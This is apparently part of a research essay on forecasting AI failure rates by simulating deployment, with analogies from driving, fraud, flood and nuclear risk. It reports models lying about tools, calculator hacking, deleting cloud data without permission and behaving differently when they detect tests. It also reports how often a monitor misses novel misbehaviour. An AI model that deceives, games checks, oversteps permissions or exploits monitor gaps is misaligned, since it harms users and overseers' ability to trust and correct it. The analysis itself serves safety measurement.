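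OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, which is fairly small. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and they tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulated forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

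Williams and colleagues found that the simulator was better than OpenAI's older tests at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The older tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold and both methods could make a prediction, the simulator got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Across all categories that changed this much, including those the older tests don't cover, the simulator was right 84% of the time.

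Developers can't know before a release which rates will change by 1.5-fold, so they can't tell which forecasts deserve this much trust. Across the 27 cases where both methods applied, regardless of the size of the change, the simulator was right in 20 and the older tests in 16.

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
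|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulator's forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, where the rate tripled almost exactly as predicted. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, which it predicted would nearly disappear. That rate also tripled, and was 21 times the forecast. In 200,000 conversations, the forecast rate amounts to three or four cases and the real rate to about 70, a difference too large for chance to explain.

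The researchers had planned to show that their forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change. The score they registered for this, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed count. If a forecast is p and K of N replies fail, the score is

−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulator scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no support to their hypothesis (p = 0.66). It had also failed with the forecasts from before the release (p = 0.64).

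This average depends heavily on a few common failures. The simulator's largest loss was on fabricated facts, where GPT-5.2's rate was a much better predictor. Without that category, the simulator would have had the better average. The researchers had first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured their method. They corrected the error during the analysis, which changed the result for that category.

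It remains unclear whether the simulator is better than assuming no change. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly to be expected, because assuming no change is bound to do well where little changes. But developers run simulators mainly to be warned of large changes, and the simulator gave that warning for lying about tools.

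It also predicted rates better than the older tests did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the older tests' predictions after seeing the results.

### Errors from the environment and from the traffic

The extra run in which GPT-5.4 answers conversations from its own deployment makes it possible to split a forecast's error into two factors:

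forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old traffic / simulated rate on new traffic) × (simulated rate on new traffic / real rate).

The first factor is the error from changed traffic, and the second is the error from the simulated environment.

The environment was the main source of error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. A harder problem is that a replay cannot fully reproduce the changing outside world that tools such as web search depend on.

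The two factors can also cancel. If the old traffic makes a forecast 1.5 times too high and the environment makes it 1.5 times too low, the forecast will be right by luck. Switching to newer traffic would then make the forecast worse.

The traffic mattered less here partly because it had little chance to change between the GPT-5 models, which followed one another within months in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness when a new model gives users something quite different to do. Even without a new model, failure rates moved from week to week, and the typical variation within one deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Still, it suggests that forecasts are best when they are based on the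 most recent conversations.

OpenAI now measures the environment error before a release by having the current model replay its own conversations. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported a median environment error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content, mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance. To reduce the effect of such errors, it simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations and forecast only the change between them. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels. But the distortion may depend on the model, for example if only one of them tends to misuse a browser.

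OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included simulated forecasts and warned that some of the estimates had significant biases. These forecasts should have allowed a second test by the time GPT-5.6 came out, but OpenAI had by then changed its simulation software so much that it could not compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. A developer that improves its simulator can therefore lose the chance to check its earlier forecasts, unless it keeps the old measuring procedure running until the results are in.

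### Old public conversations

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could make forecasts from public ones. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release, and replayed 100,000 of them using each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the simulation correctly predicted which would have the lower rate of a given failure, compared with 50% for guessing.

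Using conversations that were two or three years old thus increased the average error by only about 40%. However, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which added two more models to the comparison, found that errors for the six categories most closely related to agents, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used in the paper had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools, so the old conversations offer few chances for those failures to occur.

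The old traffic was adequate for forecasting failures that depend on what people talk about, but poor for those that depend on what the model can do. An average error can hide this difference.

### Agents with simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they may run hundreds of commands that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex.

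To make the invented results realistic, the researchers gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model a real and a simulated run of the same task and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this environment, its failure rates were similar to the real ones.

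The 49.5% figure depends on the judge. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both judge and agent, the simulated run won only 42% of the time.

OpenAI has since used the method to forecast how its models would behave when used inside the company. A simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI then monitored the model's internal use, it found increases "of similar magnitude", but it did not publish the two figures side by side. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks and found about half as many of the more serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

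Models may also behave differently if they notice that a situation is artificial. Replayed chat conversations seem to avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests. Simulated tools are riskier. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that inconsistencies in their output can reveal the simulation, and that newer models are better at spotting them.

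A simulator that models recognise may overestimate failures as easily as underestimate them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed what the test measured succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because the latter took the warnings for an attack.

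### Crash rates in driving simulators

Driving simulators can be compared with real accident statistics. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) tested two models of how human drivers' behaviour varies. The first used a normal distribution, in which extreme behaviour is very rare, and produced no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles. The real rate of about two crashes per million miles would give around 70. The second used a shifted power law, which has a heavier tail, and produced 3.1 crashes per million miles.

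The difference between 3.1 and 2 crashes per million miles was not statistically significant, but this is only weak support for the power law because the second simulation was short. Judging from the published test statistic, it covered only about 1.3 million miles and contained about four crashes, so the simulator's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The comparison clearly rules out the normal distribution. The power law remains plausible, but its crash rate is uncertain.

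It also differs from OpenAI's test in that the accident statistics already existed. Some simulators are even built using such statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated crash types occur about as often as the real ones. This is a sensible way to fit a simulator, but a later match with the same statistics is no evidence of how well it would predict crashes of a new automated car.

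*TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, would crash about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware's record on real roads could test this estimate, but the two would not cover the same failures. The simulator gave Autoware's planning software the true positions of everything around the car, so perception errors could not occur. The estimate therefore omits crashes that depend on both perception and planning, like the one Norden and colleagues found in OpenPilot.

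### How the errors carry over to joint failures

None of these studies forecast a joint failure probability. The calculations that follow are therefore not theirs, though they use the studies' figures.

Since P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), the errors in the two factors multiply. If both factors are too low by 1.75-fold, the average error in OpenAI's study, the joint estimate is too low by about 3-fold. If one is too low and the other too high by the same factor, the errors cancel. If one has the average error and the other has an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, in the same direction, the joint estimate is wrong by about 36-fold.

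A simulator's errors for two systems seem more likely to be in the same direction than to cancel. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 too high and one exact to the published precision. All nine that missed by at least 1.5-fold were too low. These forecasts cover different failures of only one model, but a flaw in a simulated environment could easily suppress the failures of two systems that both run in it.

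An estimate with a 3-fold error would still be useful. In the running example, the hard tasks make joint failures 81 times as common as independence predicts, so an estimate that was 3-fold too low would still be 27 times the independence prediction. But assuming only a 1.75-fold error for P(B given A) is optimistic, because the simulator would have to reproduce the particular situations in which A fails, and nobody has measured how well it does that.

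The number of conversations also limits how precisely a joint failure probability can be forecast and checked. In a forecast from 200,000 conversations, the two systems in the running example would fail together about 16 times, compared with 0.2 times if their failures were independent. In 700,000 real conversations after release, they would fail together about 57 times. A study as large as OpenAI's could therefore forecast this joint probability and check it, with a sampling error of roughly 30%.

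The study could not forecast a joint probability of one in a million or check such a forecast. A failure that rare would occur about once in the whole sample of 1.3 million conversations, and there is a 27% chance that it would not occur at all. The 200,000 conversations used for a forecast would most likely contain no case. The study adds half a failure to every count to avoid forecasts of zero, so the forecast would be 2.5 in a million whether the true figure was one in a million or one in a billion. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy but have not tried it.

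The GPT-5.5 system card provides figures that can be used to estimate the probability that an agent and its monitor fail together. In simulated internal coding tasks, the agent seriously misbehaved in 0.01% of cases. The monitor read each of 21 real transcripts of such behaviour ten times, and gave a high enough severity rating 97.6% of the time. Multiplying 0.01% by the remaining 2.4% gives a joint failure probability of about 2.4 in a million.

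This figure is probably too low. The 0.01% came from the monitor, so the estimate leaves out any misbehaviour the monitor missed. Also, 21 transcripts are too few to show that the miss rate is as low as 2.4%, especially since all the misses could come from a single transcript that was difficult for the monitor.

OpenAI also tested how well the monitor caught kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe, by removing each category from them in turn. The monitor then gave the highest relevant rating to fewer than half of the serious cases, so the chance of missing a new kind of misbehaviour would rise from 2.4% to more than 50%. If the agent still misbehaved in 0.01% of cases, but always in new ways, the joint probability would rise more than 20-fold, to over 50 in a million. Most of the cases that missed the highest rating still received the next one down, so OpenAI could catch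 them by having people review lower ratings as well, though reviewers would have many more transcripts to read.

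## Calibrating a simulator when its parameters change

A simulator's parameters, such as the share of hard tasks and each system's failure rate on them, have to be estimated from data. If a simulator of one system reproduces the observed failure rate, it is at least right about the quantity of interest. With two systems, very different sets of parameters can reproduce both individual failure rates but imply different probabilities of joint failure. The true parameters may also change after the simulator is fitted, and joint failures are usually too rare to reveal the change quickly.

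### From observations to parameters

Builders usually calibrate a simulator by choosing some observations, adjusting the parameters until the simulated output resembles them, testing the match, and revising the model if the match is poor. Bai, Balch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* that this loop may never produce a satisfactory model. They add that even when the match is good, other parameter values might match equally well, and the simulator may still be wrong about outputs that nobody compared.

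A careful version of the procedure comes from research on payment fraud. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, lets fraud victims ask for their money back, but banks can return only what is still in the accounts that received it. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated how fast fraudsters move the money on and how fast victims and banks react. They calibrated the simulator as follows:

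1. They marked every parameter as taken from a document, fitted to data, or assumed.
2. They paired each fitted parameter with one statistic that Brazil's central bank had published for 2025. For example, they fitted the share of accounts that fraudsters use to the share of contested money that banks returned in full.
3. They ran the simulator with trial values and narrowed the range until its output matched each statistic. Three of the parameters affect the same total, so they adjusted those in turn.
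4. They froze the parameters and ran the simulator again with new random numbers. A parameter passed if the real statistic was within two standard errors of the new average.

All four fitted parameters passed. The simulator narrowly failed a further check on the share of money that banks did not return (63.8%, compared with 61.3% in reality). The overall recovery rate matched well, but this adds little evidence because the rate is the sum of two already fitted shares.

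Rerunning the simulator with new random numbers can show that a fit wasn't a fluke of the simulation. But showing that the simulator predicts data it was not fitted to requires observations that the builder has held back, preferably from a later period, because the simulator is meant to predict later failures.

### Parameter sets that fit equally well

In the running example, let h be the share of hard tasks, a each system's failure rate on hard tasks, and e its failure rate on easy ones. If the two systems fail independently on any given task,

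single failure rate = h × a + (1 − h) × e

joint failure probability = h × a² + (1 − h) × e².

An operator who knows only that each system fails on 1 task in 1,000 has one equation for three unknowns, and every parameter set in this table satisfies it.

| Share of hard tasks | Failure rate on hard tasks | Failure rate on easy tasks | Joint failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1% | 1 |
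| 10% | 0.91% | 0.01% | 8.3 |
| 1% | 9.01% | 0.01% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 90.01% | 0.01% | 810 |

Measuring the single failure rates more precisely would not help, because all four sets predict the same rates. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Zeimarani and colleagues acknowledge it in their simulator, where several combinations of account balances, activity and reporting habits could produce the same published totals.

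Bai and colleagues propose keeping every parameter set that the data do not reject, instead of choosing one. They call the result an eligibility set:

E = {θ : d(simulated output with parameters θ, observed data) ≤ η}.

Here d is a measure of distance, such as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and η is a threshold. The tester chooses η so that the true parameters would pass at least 95% of the time. The eligibility set then contains the true parameters with 95% confidence, even if the data could never identify them uniquely. The tester calculates the joint failure probability for every combination of parameter values in the eligibility set and reports the lowest and highest results as a range.

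That range is very wide when we know only the single failure rates. All four rows of the table fit those rates, and so does a set in which both systems always fail on 0.1% of tasks and never fail on the rest. So the joint probability could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 in a million. The upper end is the Fréchet–Hoeffding bound. The lower end is 1 instead of 0 only because, in this simulator, the same tasks are hard for both systems.

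Counting joint failures helps much more. Suppose the operator runs both systems on the same 100,000 tasks and sees 8 joint failures. A 95% interval for the joint probability is then about 35 to 158 in a million. If the single failure rates and the rate on easy tasks are known, the eligible sets range from 2.4% hard tasks with a 3.8% failure rate on those tasks to 0.5% hard tasks with an 18% failure rate, and only the third row of the table is still eligible.

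The guarantee assumes that some choice of parameters makes the simulator correct. If a shared server causes some of the failures and the simulator doesn't include that server, the method may still keep some parameter sets, but none is correct. Checking parameter sets one at a time also becomes impractical when there are many parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest searching directly for the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest, but leave the method for doing so to later work.

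### Two changes that raise the single rates equally

Suppose the operator has established that the third row is right, and each system's own failure rate then rises 1.9-fold. The cause could be twice as many hard tasks, or an update that doubles both systems' failure rate on hard tasks.

| | Before | Twice as many hard tasks | Twice the failure rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard tasks | 1% | 2% | 1% |
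| Failure rate on hard tasks | 9.01% | 9.01% | 18.02% |
| Single failures per 1,000 tasks | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Joint failures per million tasks | 81 | 162 | 325 |
| Inflation over independence | 81 | 45 | 90 |
| Chance that B fails when A fails | 8.1% | 8.5% | 17% |

The joint probability quadruples after the update because both systems have to fail on the same hard task. It is therefore proportional to how common hard tasks are and to the square of the systems' failure rate on them. If hard tasks become k times as common and each system becomes m times as likely to fail on them, single failures on hard tasks rise by a factor of km and joint failures by a factor of km².

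From the single rates, the operator learns only that km is about 2. Hard tasks might even have become half as common but four times as likely to cause a failure, which would make joint failures eight times as frequent as before. The operator also cannot assume that the inflation over independence is still 81. Multiplying 81 by the new independence product gives 293 joint failures per million tasks, which is wrong in both cases.

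Other measurements can distinguish the two changes, but they take different amounts of time. The following estimates assume 1,000 tasks a day and an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. The operator needs about 12 days to notice that a single failure rate has risen. Running system B on the tasks that A has failed would then show whether B fails on 8.5% or 17% of them, but this takes about 100 of A's failures, or 53 days. Sorting incoming tasks into hard and easy is much quicker, because about 1,000 tasks, or one day's traffic, are enough to tell whether the share of hard tasks has doubled. However, someone must be able to recognise a hard task before a system fails on it.

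If only the dependence between the systems changes, the operator has to count joint failures, and would need about four months to notice a doubling from 81 to 162 per million.

### How much of the past to keep

The simplest way to keep a simulator current is to calibrate it only on recent data. Williams and colleagues' results for ChatGPT, whose failure rates changed from week to week, support this approach. But when joint failures are rare, a short record may contain almost none to calibrate on.

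Suppose the joint probability in the running example has risen steadily over the past year and is now 81 in a million, twice what it was a year ago. The year's data contain about 22 joint failures. The average over the year is 25% below the current probability, and its random error is about 16%. The average over the past three months is only 6% too low, but it is based on about 7 joint failures, so its random error is about 36%. Using seven or eight months of data minimizes the combined error, which is then about 26%.

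Flood researchers face the same trade-off over much longer periods. Wong, Klufas and colleagues (2017), in *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard*, used 137 years of sea levels at Delfzijl in the Netherlands to estimate the 100-year surge level, the height that a storm surge exceeds once a century on average. Their estimates from different 30-year periods ranged from 412 to 490 cm, which they took as a sign that the risk changes over time. But each estimate had a 90% interval between 146 and 285 cm wide, so chance could explain much of the variation. They needed about 70 years of data for stable estimates, and the oldest of those years may no longer be relevant.

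When the date of a change is known, the builder can split the data at that date. Zeimarani and colleagues did this for the February 2026 rules that required Brazilian banks to freeze money as soon as they were notified of a fraud. They kept the parameters fitted to 2025 and switched on the new rules in the simulator. The simulated recovery rate rose from 9.6% to 11.4%, while the real one rose from 9.0% to 14.2%, so the simulator reproduced about a third of the increase.

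They reported the misfit and did not refit the model. They could have matched the new recovery rate by assuming that victims reported fraud much faster. But banks in the simulator would then have recovered 38% to 40% of the money through their own precautionary freezes, when the real figure was 17.9%. If they had compared only the recovery rate, they might have wrongly accepted faster reporting as the explanation.

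The mix of cases appears to have changed, because in the published statistics the number of full refunds fell by 32% while the average full refund rose from 604 to 1,574 reais. A simulator with a fixed population of frauds can't reproduce that, whatever rules it uses. The data also can't be divided cleanly into periods before and after the change, because banks could adopt the new procedures at their own pace until May.

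Often nobody knows when a change happened. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Regime-aware Calibration for Black-box Social Simulators via Posterior-assisted Evolutionary Dynamic Optimization*, try to detect changes from the data. They define a regime as a period whose data one set of parameters can explain. Their method, PosEDO, trains a neural network on simulated runs to estimate which parameters could have produced a given batch of data. When a new batch arrives, PosEDO compares the parameters estimated from it with those estimated from earlier data in the same regime. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, PosEDO starts a new regime and calibrates only on data from then on.

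Watching for a worse fit would be simpler, but it can cause false alarms because the fit changes a little whenever new data arrive. In tests on two simulated financial markets, PosEDO detected changes and recovered parameters better than the alternatives. The researchers created those changes by switching the simulators' own parameters, so the tests don't show how well PosEDO works when the simulator itself is wrong. Another problem is that most batches contain no joint failures, which occur about once in 12 days in the running example.

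### Letting the parameters vary with time

A builder can also keep all the data and let the parameters follow a trend or depend on a measurable condition. For two AI systems, the share of hard tasks might depend on how many requests involve tools, which an operator can count every day. The builder can then use the whole record without assuming that the past was like the present, but the simulator needs extra parameters to describe the change.

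Carney, Kantz and Nicol (2021), in *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate*, tested this approach on Atlantic hurricanes. An older model with constant parameters fitted the updated storm record poorly. Their new model lets the number of storms and the distribution of the storms' lowest air pressures change over time (lower pressure means stronger winds). They fitted it to storms from 1851 to 1970 and, without updating it, predicted the extremes of 1971 to 2019. The observed values fell reasonably well within the 95% intervals, and shorter forecasts, over 20 and 30 years, were more accurate.

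This is encouraging, because a model of AI failures would rarely have to last 49 years without an update. But the test was easier than a real forecast. Carney and colleagues chose which parameters should vary after examining the record up to 2019, so the test period influenced the model's form, though not its fitted values. Some of the apparent rise in storm numbers may also have come from better observation, since early ships missed storms far from land. Similarly, if an AI developer improves its failure detector, the recorded failure rate can rise while the true rate stays the same.

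Modelers may not know which parameters vary. Wong and colleagues compared four flood models, one with constant parameters and three in which one or more parameters changed with the North Atlantic Oscillation, an index of air-pressure differences that affects winter storms. They weighted each model by how well it explained the data. The constant model got 42% of the weight at Delfzijl and 51% at Norfolk, Virginia, so the data did not settle whether the parameters changed.

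The constant model's estimate of the 100-year surge level in 2065 was lower than the weighted average of all four models by 3 cm at Delfzijl and 4 cm at Norfolk. The highest and lowest estimates from 30-year blocks differed by 78 cm, so in this case the length of the record mattered much more than the form of the model.

The average also had a narrower uncertainty range than the constant model alone, which could mislead a safety engineer. The researchers took one random estimate from each of the four models and averaged them, and such averages vary less than the individual estimates. They acknowledge that this dampens extreme values. An engineer who must allow for any of the models being right should look at each model's range separately, much as an eligibility set keeps all the parameters that fit.

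### Reusing old simulation runs

After recalibrating, a tester can reuse the old runs if only the mix of tasks has changed. The tester reweights them as in importance sampling, with the old mix as the proposal. Suppose 1% of tasks were hard in 1.2 million old runs, and the share has since risen to 2%. Each run on a hard task gets a weight of 2, and each run on an easy task a weight of about 0.99. The estimated joint probability rises from 81 to 162 in a million, and its relative error stays at about 10%.

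Reweighting the old runs assumes that the mix of tasks within each class hasn't changed, or at least that any change doesn't affect failures. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until every situation in a class is about equally likely to cause a failure. For joint estimates, every situation in a class must also be about equally likely to make both systems fail. Reweighting also can't account for an update to the systems, because the old runs record how the old versions behaved. The tester has to run the new versions, though the stored tasks may still be useful.

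Reweighting also fails for situations that the old runs never covered. Suppose 1% of the new tasks are in a language that no old task used, and both systems fail together on 10% of them. The true joint probability is then about 1,080 in a million, but reweighting gives about 80, because there are no old runs in that language to reweight. The one warning sign is that the weights now average 0.99 instead of 1, and testers often remove it by rescaling the weights to average exactly 1.

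Now suppose the old runs did include the language, but only in 1 task in 100,000. Twelve of the 1.2 million runs then have a weight of 1,000 each. These 12 runs have to represent all the tasks in that language, and there is a 28% chance that none of them contains a joint failure. A common check is the effective sample size, which Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, define as

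(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here it is about 109,000 for the whole set of runs, but the most important part of the estimate depends on only 12 of them, which this figure doesn't show.

### Joint extremes in a changing climate

Climate researchers regularly use simulators to estimate how often extremes will occur together as conditions change. *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate* (2024) warns that climate change can couple extremes that were once independent, which can greatly increase the risk that they occur together.

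Murphy-Barltrop, Richards and colleagues studied four neighbouring rivers in the Upper Danube basin in *Exploring climate change effects on concurrent floods and concurrent droughts* (2026). They took 50 simulations from one climate model, which differed only in natural variability, and fed them into a river model that other researchers had calibrated against measured flows. This gave them 78,250 simulated weeks for each of four 30-year periods between 1980 and 2099. They fitted a separate statistical model of extremes to each period.

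Weeks with a very low total flow across the four rivers (under 30 cubic metres per second) went from occurring about once in 718 years to once in 1.6 years. That increase combines changes in the individual rivers with changes in how they vary together. To separate the two, the study also calculated how often all four rivers passed their own once-in-ten-years levels together, with those levels set separately for each period. As with a copula, this frequency changes only if the dependence between the rivers changes.

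By this measure, simultaneous low flows became much more common, while the frequency of simultaneous floods hardly changed. Very high total flows did become more frequent, mainly because the individual rivers' floods grew larger. Dependence can therefore change for one kind of extreme but not another, even in the same four rivers. Similarly, an AI operator who finds that two systems' crashes are as dependent as before can't assume the same about their wrong answers.

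These are forecasts for a high-emissions scenario that nobody can check yet. They don't allow for errors in the climate model, and the researchers acknowledge that weekly data suit floods better than droughts, which can last for months. The researchers also refitted their statistical model to fewer simulations, down to a single 30-year run. The estimates usually stayed close to those from the full set, but the uncertainty became much larger. An AI operator with a short record would face the same uncertainty, and usually could not produce 50 alternative histories to reduce it.

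Some climate simulators have passed a check against real joint extremes. *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (2024) tested methods that turn coarse climate projections into local weather, evaluating them on 2010 to 2019. The new method, GenFocal, reproduced how often extreme heat and humidity coincided. The other methods tended to underestimate this frequency in the US Midwest, although they did better on hot, dry weather. The check tested the tendency of extremes to coincide, which is easier to verify than the probability of one very rare event.

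To estimate the probability of rarer events, Subedi and colleagues steered a machine-learning climate simulator towards weather that was both hot and dry in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, their method was between 9 and 1,413 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo. It estimates how often the event happens in the simulator, so any error in the simulator carries over to the estimate.

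When conditions change, a phrase such as "once in 718 years" can be misleading. Sande (2023) points out in *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* that the average waiting time for a failure can be infinite even if a failure is likely to happen soon. Suppose the chance of a joint failure is 50% in the first year and then halves every year as developers fix faults. There is a 67% chance of a failure within three years, but a 29% chance that none ever happens, which makes the average waiting time infinite. Sande recommends stating the probability of no failure within a fixed period, which also avoids predicting conditions beyond it.

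### Nuclear safety analyses and recorded losses

For decades, nuclear engineers have estimated the probabilities of rare accidents by working out which combinations of component failures could cause them. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared such estimates with the historical record. The highest standard estimate of the probability of core damage was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which implies 1 to 1.5 core-damage accidents over the industry's 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Three occurred if Fukushima counts as one accident, or five if each of its three damaged reactors counts separately.

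Three accidents could be bad luck, since the predicted rate would produce at least that many 8% to 19% of the time. Five would be much harder to explain that way. The difference is a matter of joint failure: one earthquake and tsunami disabled several reactors, while the safety analyses treated each reactor on its own. Large releases of radioactivity are stronger evidence against the estimates. The analyses predicted 0.1 to 0.15 of them, and there were at least two, which has a probability of about 1% or less. (One was at Chernobyl, whose reactor was of a different type from those that the figures describe.)

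To get more data, Sornette and colleagues used a list of 99 nuclear incidents that caused deaths or at least $50,000 of damage. Losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as safety analyses had predicted. To explain the gap, they used a simple model in which an incident passes through a series of stages. At each stage it continues with probability β, and the additional damage is Λ times that of the stage before. For large losses, the probability that the damage exceeds s falls roughly as

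1 / s^μ, where μ = |ln β| / ln Λ.

Fitting the model to the safety analyses gave a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, while fitting it to the recorded losses gave 0.95 and 1.10. By the model's formula, the second pair of values makes a loss 1,000 times the initial damage nearly 400 times as likely as the first pair does. Raising only β to 0.95 makes it about 75 times as likely. The effect is this large because an incident has to get through many stages to become a disaster, so small errors at each stage multiply together.

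The same can happen when an AI system has several checks that may fail one after another. Suppose an analyst estimates that each check has a 90% chance of missing an error, when the true chance is 95%. Data on any one check may not reveal the difference, but the estimated chance that all of them miss the error will be far too low.

The comparison shows how sensitive such estimates are, but it does not test the cascade model, because the researchers chose β and Λ after the fact to match the losses. They also warn that the list of incidents is non-standard and not reliable enough for policy recommendations. The list mixes many kinds of nuclear facility, while the predicted curve came from a study of power reactors in the 1970s.

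The record also shows one parameter improving while another did not. After Chernobyl, safety measures reduced the number of incidents from 3.6 a year to slightly more than 2, but the share that became very costly did not change significantly. An analyst who saw only the drop in incidents might have concluded that the industry had also become better at containing them.

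## Scenario models and expert judgement

Many AI systems work in settings that nobody can simulate faithfully, such as a supply chain or a financial market. An analyst can still list what might go wrong, give each event a probability and a cost, and state how the events depend on one another. Tunctürk and colleagues did this for their three voting models, but they could take the failure rates from test runs. Without test runs, the analyst has to borrow numbers from a similar case or ask experts for them.

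### Borrowed loss distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a "lookalike distribution" from an older process with better records. For a warehouse robot that uses AI vision, the analyst might start with the picking times of ordinary machines. One option is to add a small probability ε of something much worse:

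picking time with AI = an ordinary machine's time, with probability 1 − ε; an extreme time, with probability ε.

Experts choose ε and the distribution of extreme times until there are enough data to replace their guesses. The other option is to keep the old distribution and refit it as records of the AI system come in.

Perrier's example is a company that each day forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. AI first takes over the picking, then all three steps.

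| Step | Without AI | With AI, usually | With AI, occasionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Normal, standard deviation 15% | Normal, standard deviation 10% | Lognormal, mean 3.7 |
| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto (very heavy tail) |
| Delivery time | Lognormal, mean 3.1 | Lognormal, mean 2.4 | Weibull |

A Gaussian copula links the three steps, and the simulation sums their results. Perrier also built a Markov chain model, in which each step moves between working, minor failure and major failure with fixed probabilities. The two models use different scales, so only comparisons within each model are meaningful.

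| | No AI | AI picking only | AI in all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: average total | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Copula: chance of a total above 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Copula: average of the worst 5% | 50 | 45 | 63 |
| Markov chain: average total | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain: chance of a total above 100 | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Markov chain: average of the worst 5% | 130 | 166 | 211 |

Full use of AI makes the worst days worse in both models, but it makes bad days rarer in the copula model and more common in the Markov chain. Using AI only for picking improves the worst 5% of days in one model and worsens them in the other. A company that built only one of the models would not know that its conclusion depended on which one it chose.

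None of the numbers was measured on an AI system. The shapes of the non-AI distributions follow common practice in forecasting, transport and inventory research, but their parameters are illustrative. The AI distributions are assumptions, including the 2% chance of an extreme result in forecasting and picking. Perrier describes the correlations only in words, as moderate between forecasting and picking and weaker between picking and delivery.

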